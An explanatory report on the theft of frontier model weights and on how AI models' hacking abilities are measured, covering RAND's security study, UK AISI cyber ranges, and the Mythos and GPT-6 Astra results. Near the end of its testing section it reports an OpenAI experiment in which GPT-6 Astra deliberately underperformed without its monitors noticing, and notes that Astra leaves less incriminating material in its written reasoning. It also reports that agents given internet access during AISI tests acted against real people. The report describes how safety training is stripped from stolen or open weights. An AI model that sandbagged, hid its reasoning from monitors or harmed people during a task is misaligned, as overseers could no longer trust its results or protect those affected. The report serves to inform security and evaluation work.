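# AI assistance for cyberattacks and the security of frontier model weights

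## What are model weights, and what would a thief gain from them?

Attackers use AI models to find flaws in software and break into networks. A foreign government or criminal group could also copy the most capable models by copying the files that hold their weights. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it answers. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. The concern centres on frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most capable models existing when they are developed, because they cost the most to build and a thief could do the most damage with them.

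RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government for a study of AI security. It limited the study to model weights because they bring together everything expensive about a model: computing power, training data and improvements in method.

### How training produces weights, and how companies run them

A language model is a neural network: layers of simple processing units, each of which passes numbers on to units in the next layer. A weight is the strength of one of those connections. At the outset the weights are random and the network produces nonsense. Training software then feeds it a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Over an enormous number of repetitions the predictions become good.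 No engineer picks any of the values. (The word "parameters" covers the weights and a smaller set of related learned numbers; in discussions of theft the two words mean the same thing.)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers. Developers use this stage to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, too. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

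The size of the resulting file follows from one multiplication. A common format stores each parameter in two bytes, so a model with one trillion parameters needs

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or about 2 terabytes.

Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders have to estimate how large the weights are. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, put the files of today's leading models at several terabytes and called carrying one out of a company "non-trivial but possible". Several terabytes would fit on a portable drive from an electronics shop.

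Running a trained model is called inference. Two terabytes of weights do not fit in the memory of a single accelerator, the kind of chip that does this arithmetic, so serving software divides them among a group of chips that work on each request together. A company with millions of users runs many such groups, each with its own full copy of the weights, and often rents space for them in other firms' data centres. Customers type into an app, or their programs send requests through an application programming interface (API), and they receive only the answers, not the weights.

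A commercial model's weights are harder to guard than a file nobody uses, because the model has to be online all day. RAND notes that this limits how far a company can isolate it. The same study also finds that most people who work with a model only need to send it inputs and never need to read the full set of weights, which helps defenders.

### What a thief gains

A thief would first gain a model without spending the money and time needed to develop it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These estimates are old. Training now costs more, and newer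 models that work through long chains of intermediate steps use more computing power per answer. But training a model still costs far more than running a copy, and the training figures exclude salaries and failed experiments. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a theft might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise be.

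A thief who runs a stolen model on their own machines also escapes the developer's supervision. When a company runs a closed model on its own systems, it can watch for misuse and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recently found people using Claude in ways that could have supported biological weapons development, and banned them.

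The model's refusals would not last long either, because whoever holds the weights can retrain them to remove the safety training they contain. The evidence comes from open-weight models, because anyone who downloads their published weights has the same access as a thief. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people can disable the safeguards of such models by retraining them on harmful examples. Developers have tried to make models resist this, and filtering dangerous material out of the training data works much better than adding defences afterwards, though it can also remove useful abilities. A stolen closed model may well be easier to strip of its safeguards than a published one, because its developer expected to rely on monitoring and filters outside the model and so had less reason to build in resistance to tampering.

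The thief can train the model further for uses such as hacking or surveillance. A stolen model that the developer has not yet released may be worth more than any model on the market. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee imagines a company whose internal model makes its AI research five times faster. A lagging country that stole the model could speed up its own research in the same way.

Banerjee doubts, with reason, that stealing a model would be profitable. A thief who sold access to it would advertise the crime and compete with a company that has more chips and lower costs. If the developer had trained the model to react to a secret phrase, it could identify the stolen copy by typing that phrase into the thief's service. These are reasons not to sell access publicly, but they do not apply to a government that uses its copy in private or a gang that runs the model for its own frauds.

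Nevo argues that how long stolen weights stay valuable depends on their purpose, though some people doubt that they stay valuable for long, since a better model appears every few months. An ageing model loses value in an economic race between countries, but one that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its maker has released a better one. That seems right for weapons whose effects do not depend on the state of the defences. It is less clear for hacking, because defenders with newer models may already have found and fixed the flaws that the stolen one would exploit.

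Free alternatives also lower the value of a theft. The *International AI Safety Report* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports Anthropic's September 2026 claim that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could hack about as well as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for that skill. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so its claim needs independent confirmation. If it is correct, a criminal who wants that level of hacking ability doesn't need to steal Mythos. A thief gains only what the stolen model can do beyond the best free one, so the newest models and the unreleased ones are most worth protecting.

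### What a thief still needs

RAND lists only two prerequisites for using stolen weights: computing power for inference, and knowledge of the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together. Needing the architecture is a weak barrier, because many employees know it, it is small enough to memorize, and a thief can infer much of it from the weights. A weight file at least lists the blocks of numbers and their sizes, and often their names, as an answer in the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* notes. Nevo cautions that a thief cannot always reconstruct the whole design, and that getting a model running takes some knowledge of machine learning. The thief therefore also needs engineers and serving software, which they could adapt from the free programs that people use for open-weight models.

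Chips are the more serious constraint, and how serious depends on what the thief wants. A two-terabyte model would fill the memory of ten 200-gigabyte accelerators, which a criminal group could rent. A government would need a data centre to run thousands of copies at once for research or a large hacking campaign, and so would anyone planning substantial further training.

### Why a theft cannot be undone

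Someone who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice for months, or ever. A company can change a stolen password so that it stops working, but it can't disable stolen weights, which work wherever they are and can be copied again in hours. Arrests and sanctions may punish the thief without recovering the weights. Experience with published models shows how little a developer can do once others have copies. Hosting sites can delete theirs, which deters casual users, but determined users keep their copies or find others, and the developer can't make anyone install a correction. In 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly.

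### Losses that resemble weight theft

News reports often use "stealing a model" for events in which nobody takes the weights. The most common is unauthorised use, in which an intruder obtains a customer's API key, or finds a server that somebody left open, and runs the model at the victim's expense. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes attackers who sent instructions to a decoy that the security company Symantec had set up, believing it was an unprotected model. LLMjacking can do real harm while it lasts, but the intruder does not get the weights, and the owner can stop the misuse by cancelling the key or closing the server.

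The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines distillation as training a second model on the outputs of a first, so that the second learns to reproduce the first's knowledge and abilities. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. It becomes adversarial when a competitor puts questions to a rival's model in bulk, against the terms of service, and trains on the answers, as US companies and officials accuse several Chinese firms of doing. It can require little data: some researchers have improved a model markedly with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Toner insists, however, that distillation cannot steal a whole model. It supplies training data, but the copier still has to build and train a model of its own. A White House memorandum condemning the practice, quoted by Asia Times, also says that models made this way "do not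 replicate the full performance of the original". Guarding the weight file does not prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers. Defenders can detect the pattern only by monitoring accounts.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how behind a model, including its design, the order of its training steps, and ideas that researchers have yet to try. Toner observes that such a secret may be only a sentence or two long, so a spy could copy it from an internal chat or an employee could take it to their next job. Limits on moving large files therefore do little to protect it. A thief who steals weights gets one finished model but, as Banerjee argues, learns rather little about how to make the next. A rival with plenty of chips could use stolen insights to build its own model, and then a better one. An intruder who has reached the weights has probably already had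 access to the insights.

### The vocabulary of a break-in

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the owner did not allow, and an exploit is the code or method that uses it. A zero-day is a flaw the software's maker does not know about, so the maker has had no days to fix it and no patch exists. An N-day is a flaw that is already public but that some owners have not yet patched, and attackers take advantage of the delay.

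The first machine an intruder enters usually doesn't hold the data they want. Lateral movement means moving from there to other machines inside the network, gathering passwords and permissions along the way. Exfiltration means carrying data out without permission. Nevo points out that zero-days can help an attacker at each of these stages, and he considers machine learning software less well protected than most because its makers have been in a hurry.

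Insiders need none of this because they already have authorised access, which they misuse for money, from conviction or under threat. Companies disagree on whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders. Nevo calculates the risk if 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98% sure of each one. The chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is nearly two in three. The 98% is his assumption, and the calculation treats each person's decision as independent of the others'. Even so, it explains why security specialists care so much about how many people have access.

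### How the two halves of the subject meet

A model that hacks well is worth stealing, and governments already treat such models as a source of power. In *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, Martin (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capability. Chen was warning about China's defences. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, and his remarks are not evidence of a plan to steal them. But an intelligence service that rates a foreign model so highly has an obvious reason to want a copy.

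A model that is good at hacking can also help attackers steal the weights of other models. It can look for flaws in the software around the weights, and perhaps weaken the encryption that protects them. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports a warning from the US National Security Agency that discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate one. Banerjee thinks it very unlikely that AI will enable weak groups to steal a leading developer's weights, and worries more about states, which are dangerous even without AI. Hacking ability and theft could reinforce each other, since a group that had stolen one strong hacking model could use it, without oversight, to help steal the developer's next one. But the developer has the newer model and can search its own systems for flaws first. Which side gains more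 depends on uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with the other tools available.

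## How is AI's help to attackers measured, and what do the tests show?

Measuring uplift means comparing the same attacker with and without AI. For a given target and time limit,

uplift = chance of success with AI − chance of success with the attacker's other tools.

The second term matters because search engines, free hacking software and published exploits already help attackers a great deal. A model that only repeats a public tutorial adds nothing. Biology studies usually express this comparison as a ratio. For example, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet.

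Most published cyber tests measure what a model can do by itself, rather than how much it helps an attacker. Evaluators connect the model to software that lets it run commands and read the results, which makes it an agent. They give it a target and count its successes. An agent that succeeds at a task 70% of the time offers little to a professional who would succeed 95% of the time alone, but a great deal to a beginner who would succeed 2% of the time. An agent that always gets stuck halfway scores zero, but it might still save the professional days of work.

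The two quantities are still related, because a beginner who can get and run the agent should do at least as well as the agent does alone. In the example, that means an uplift of at least 68 percentage points. So as models have learned to finish whole tasks, tests of models working alone have become more informative about how much AI helps beginners, though they remain a poor guide to how much it helps experts.

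### Studies of people

In 2024, Meta directly compared how people performed with and without its Llama 3 405B model. It recruited 62 employees, half of them experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each attempted one simulated hacking challenge with only internet access, then another of similar difficulty with the model as well. Neither group did significantly better with the model. Because everyone used the model second, practice should have improved their results in that round, which makes the null result more convincing. But Llama 3 is far weaker than the models of 2026, so the trial is weak evidence of how much those models help attackers.

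More recent studies have paired people with newer models but have not measured uplift. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live university contest with challenges written for the event, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. Each participant received an account for an AI assistant, and the researchers ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. They could compare people using AI with AI alone, but not with unaided people. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent to attempt tasks from a national competition. A case study of one student can show where a beginner gets stuck, but not how much AI helps beginners in general.

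### Hacking puzzles

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the solver must exploit a weakness in a specially prepared system to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. Evaluators like the format because a computer can check the answer. Cybench, which researchers at Stanford University published in 2024, collects 40 such puzzles from four competitions and ranks them by how long the fastest human team took, from a few minutes to almost 25 hours. Without hints, the best models of that year solved only puzzles that had taken the fastest team 11 minutes or less. By early 2026, Anthropic's strongest models could solve practically all 40. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated because it can no longer show which of two strong models is better.

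AISI tests models on its own set of about 95 short tasks in four grades of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with a technical job and little security knowledge, and the hardest require ten or more years of experience. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports expert-level pass rates from a later round on AISI's advanced tasks of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos. These rates are too close to rank the two models.

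OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model it released in September, also reports that the company is retiring two sets of hacking tasks, its internal capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench. Its models had saturated both, leaving little room to measure improvement. Such puzzles also test skills one at a time, so a high score doesn't show whether a model can combine those skills across a network it has never seen.

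### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI assigns a human time to each of its short tasks, runs the models, and estimates the task length at which each model would succeed 80% of the time. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refers to the time an expert would need, not the time the model took.

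In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold. The revised estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. Figures from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

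Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of faster growth, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did so with the sixth once AISI lifted the limit on computing. No one knows how quickly either model's reliability would fall on work lasting days.

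### The Last Ones, a simulated company network

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks. It can be used to test whether a model can carry a break-in from one machine to the next. AISI's range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines divided among four subnets (separate sections of the network). The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It allows each run up to 100 million tokens.

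| Model | AISI's results published | Complete attacks | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | none | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps on average |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July 2026 | none reported | stalled after about step 11 |
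| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | July 2026 | none reported | less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

With three successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the results in the table cannot establish that the newer Mythos was better on this range. Other evidence suggests that it was. The newer version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range with industrial control systems, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

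The July results come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On the range, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. On the short tasks, it was only four months behind. Lower cost is another reason to watch open-weight models. A run using the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

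### The arithmetic of long attacks

If an attack has 32 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, the whole attack succeeds with probability p^32:

0.80^32 ≈ 0.0008, or about 0.08%

0.95^32 ≈ 0.19, or about 19%

A moderate gain in reliability can therefore turn a model that almost never finishes into one that finishes one time in five. By the same formula, the first Mythos version, which finished 3 in 10 attempts, has a reliability of about 96% per step, and the newer version, which finished 6 in 10, has a little over 98%.

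Real attacks differ from the formula in ways that mostly favour the attacker. An agent that fails at a step can usually try again. With one retry, a step that works 80% of the time fails both times only 4% of the time. The chance of completing all 32 steps then rises from 0.08% to 27%, and with two retries it is 77%. This assumes that each retry is as likely to work as the first try and that a failure has no consequences. On a monitored network, a failed attempt may raise an alarm, and the agent may not get to try again.

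Steps also depend on one another. If every failure had the same cause, such as missing a technique that the agent finds either early or not at all, an 80% success rate per step would mean 80% overall. Steps differ in difficulty too. Thirty-one steps at 99.9% and one at 20% give the same 19% overall as thirty-two steps at 95%, but in the first case mastering the one hard step would raise the total to about 97%. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, which looks more like a specific obstacle than an equal chance of failure at every step. AISI cautions that one cannot tell from such a result whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost its way in a long plan.

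### Zero Energy, a harder range

The Last Ones is an easy target, with weaknesses that its builders planted. AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Zero Energy represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and security software on its machines. The agent starts with a network connection but no login, and must gain administrative control of the research domain without any planted weaknesses to exploit.

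In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. Twelve successes without a failure suggest a true success rate of at least 74% under the same conditions, which is much stronger evidence than the scattered successes on The Last Ones.

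Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The agents formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The result surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

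An error in the router's setup helped the agents by letting them reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the outer machines. They still had no passwords, but they began with something close to an established foothold. AISI plans to correct the error and test two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside. Until then, the result is good evidence of what these models can do once inside a well-secured network, but weaker evidence of whether they can get in.

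### How closely the tests resemble real attacks

No security team defended either network. On The Last Ones, an agent could set off any number of alarms without penalty. Zero Energy added automated protection on individual machines, but no person or AI responded to alerts. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

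A separate test gives some reason to think that evading detection is harder for models than breaking in. Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 22 short challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% with Sol to 100% with Astra, while success at evading detection, the skill that matters most against an alert defender, rose only from 51% to 52%. The evasion score is based on only a handful of the challenges.

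The targets were also simpler than most companies' networks. Zero Energy is small and has no real users, no old systems and no cloud services. It ran without one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords, because that protection worked badly in the simulation. Some of these differences make it harder to attack than a real company, since forgotten servers and careless users give intruders openings that the simulation lacks. Haigh thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

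Another problem with tests that use published flaws is that a model may have memorized the answers. OpenAI's system card describes such a case on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore suspects the model's perfect score is inflated. It built a second version of the test using only flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

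AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled. That is the right way to measure what a model can do, and what a thief who stripped the safeguards from a stolen copy could do with it. A criminal using the public version faces refusals and monitoring, and gets only the help that the filters don't block. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026) reports that, on a set of known flaws in common server programs, GPT-6 Astra refused every task with its filters on, while GPT-6 Cyber, a version for vetted security professionals, completed 95%. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open-weight models.

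By contrast, limits on computing make the tests understate what models can do. AISI limits its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. Without the cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon. On the ranges it allows up to 100 million tokens, and on The Last Ones the newest models were still making progress when they reached that limit. A state could use many more. AISI adds that better supporting software or a human steering the agent might also improve results, and it calls its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

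A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it deliberately did badly, its developer would underestimate it. In an experiment, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform and found that it could do so without its monitors noticing. This does not show that Astra underperformed in its cyber tests, where its scores rose steeply. OpenAI searches the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how evaluators will grade it, but this catches only what the model writes down, and Astra writes less incriminating material in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI also tries to make its tests more like real use, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

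Realistic tests can also put people at risk. AISI used to give agents internet access in some tests, because real attackers have it. In August 2026 it reported that agents had used that access to act against real people, and it suspended its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. The Zero Energy runs took place with the internet off, so the agents, unlike real attackers, could not look anything up.

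### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI grades its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, which has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

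GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, and part of the evidence for that rating is benchmark scores. On SRE-Bench, in which a model must work out how a program functions without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of challenges within four tries, against 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of 22 targets modelled on OpenAI's internal systems, Astra broke 10 and Sol broke one. These results show a large improvement, but neither test involved critical systems in real use. The evidence most relevant to the definition of Critical comes from experiments in which Astra built working exploits for previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised but offered no ideas.

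Irregular's results support the rating less clearly. Its FrontierCyber suite sets objectives on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra met 86 of 226 objectives, compared with 34 for Sol, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as "hardened", since OpenAI and Irregular chose different targets, and they also gave the model different tools and budgets. Even so, the two systems that OpenAI describes are limited evidence for claiming "many". Zero Energy later strengthened the case under the other condition, new attacks from a general goal. AISI's researchers said their findings supported a Critical rating for both Astra models, according to News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). OpenAI wrote the threshold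 and judged its own model against it, so agreement from a government body is important evidence, though AISI's range had no defenders and included a faulty router.

OpenAI has since rated two more models Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026, and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High. On ExploitGym, where a model must turn a known flaw into a working exploit, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1%. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, also rated Critical, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Critical is the top of OpenAI's scale, so GPT-6.2 Astra has the same rating as GPT-6 Astra even though it solved Zero Energy in little more than a third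 of the time.

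## How well do AI systems find and exploit flaws in real software?

Evaluators can rule out memorised answers by having a model search real software for zero-days. The search is also useful in itself because maintainers can fix the flaws the model finds.

### How an agent looks for a flaw

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic use the model to look for security flaws in software. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet access and, in effect, ask the model to find a flaw. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to test the guess, then revises the guess and tries again. It finishes by reporting either that it found nothing or what the flaw is and how to reproduce it.

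The researchers have the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles data from the internet gets a 5. Many copies of the agent then work in parallel on different files, starting with the highest-rated. A final agent reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and important, which filters out flaws that would affect hardly anyone.

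Some flaws are much easier to confirm than others. Most of the flaws Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use. A standard tool detects these errors when they happen, so false reports are rare. Anthropic reported 112 faults that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser, and all of them were real. Logic errors, such as a login page that admits someone without a password, are harder to confirm because a tool can't recognise that the program has done something wrong.

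Searching for flaws with AI costs little by professional standards. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, including a 27-year-old one that let an outsider crash a machine remotely. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

### Finding, proving and exploiting

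When an AI agent spots a possible flaw in code, it may have misread the code, or another part of the program may stop anyone from reaching the flaw. To prove the flaw is real, the agent has to trigger it on demand, usually by making the program crash. An intruder normally wants more than a crash, such as the ability to read private data or run commands, and that requires an exploit. Modern systems have layers of protection against exploits, so writing one often means combining several flaws.

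Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not built a remote exploit from any of them. It did build exploits that give full control of a machine to someone who already has an ordinary account on it, sometimes by combining up to four flaws.

Models differ most at this last stage. Given flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, an outer layer that contains a compromised page, so these were not complete attacks on Firefox. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits and join them into whole attacks worried Anthropic more than its ability to find flaws.

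Exploits also help defenders decide what to fix first. A reviewer reading the code of FreeBSD, another operating system, might have assumed that a standard protection made one 17-year-old flaw harmless. Mythos Preview's exploit showed that the protection did not apply there and that an outsider could take over the machine.

Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This is an anecdote with no comparison group, but it suggests that the model greatly increases what beginners can do.

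### What Anthropic claimed, and what later counts show

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it claimed the model had found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Outsiders could check very little of this because developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, and Anthropic withheld details of the rest to protect users. For some of the unpatched flaws, it published cryptographic fingerprints of its reports so that others can later verify that it had them in April. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

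Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview publicly. Instead, it began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access so that they can fix their software before attackers get similar models. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners and reports that more than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source groups. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some security experts and developers objected, arguing that the world would be safer if every defender could use the model.

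Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month, the project's partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Mozilla's result is better evidence than the partners' total because its own engineers judged those flaws worth fixing.

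Anthropic also searches for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. The Decoder gives Anthropic's counts for May, and Anthropic's (2026) dashboard gives those for November. Both sets of counts cover all levels of severity.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
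| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed by November to be real. That rate may not hold for the other 31,000 or so candidates, because Anthropic sends the most serious ones for review first. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside check. An acknowledgement means only that a maintainer replied, so the table has no count of flaws that maintainers confirmed, and the number of patches is the closest substitute.

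Even that number is in dispute. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, examined the ledger in which Anthropic lists individual findings and found only 217 marked as fixed. About two months earlier, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. Between the two checks, the dashboard's total rose by 208 and the ledger's by 15. Anthropic had updated the ledger only in occasional batches, which may explain part of the gap, but for now outsiders can trace only the fixes listed in the ledger.

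Garrity also compared Claude's and the maintainers' severity ratings for findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers are better able than a model or a contractor to judge how people use their program and whether an attacker could reach the faulty part. Their ratings cast doubt on the claim of thousands of severe flaws, but not on the model's ability to find real ones. VulnCheck could attribute 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of this year's total, and knew of attackers using two of them.

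### Could cheaper models have found the same flaws?

Within days of the announcement, the security company AISLE argued that finding such flaws did not require Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, reports giving small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, the code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model identified the whole problem, another identified part of it, and a third classified the code as secure.

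Each model received the flawed function, some background and sometimes a hint about what to consider. It had no tools and could not run the program. AISLE therefore reproduced recognising a flaw in a short piece of code, but not searching a large program for flaws or confirming them by experiment. The models also outlined how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but nobody tested whether their ideas worked.

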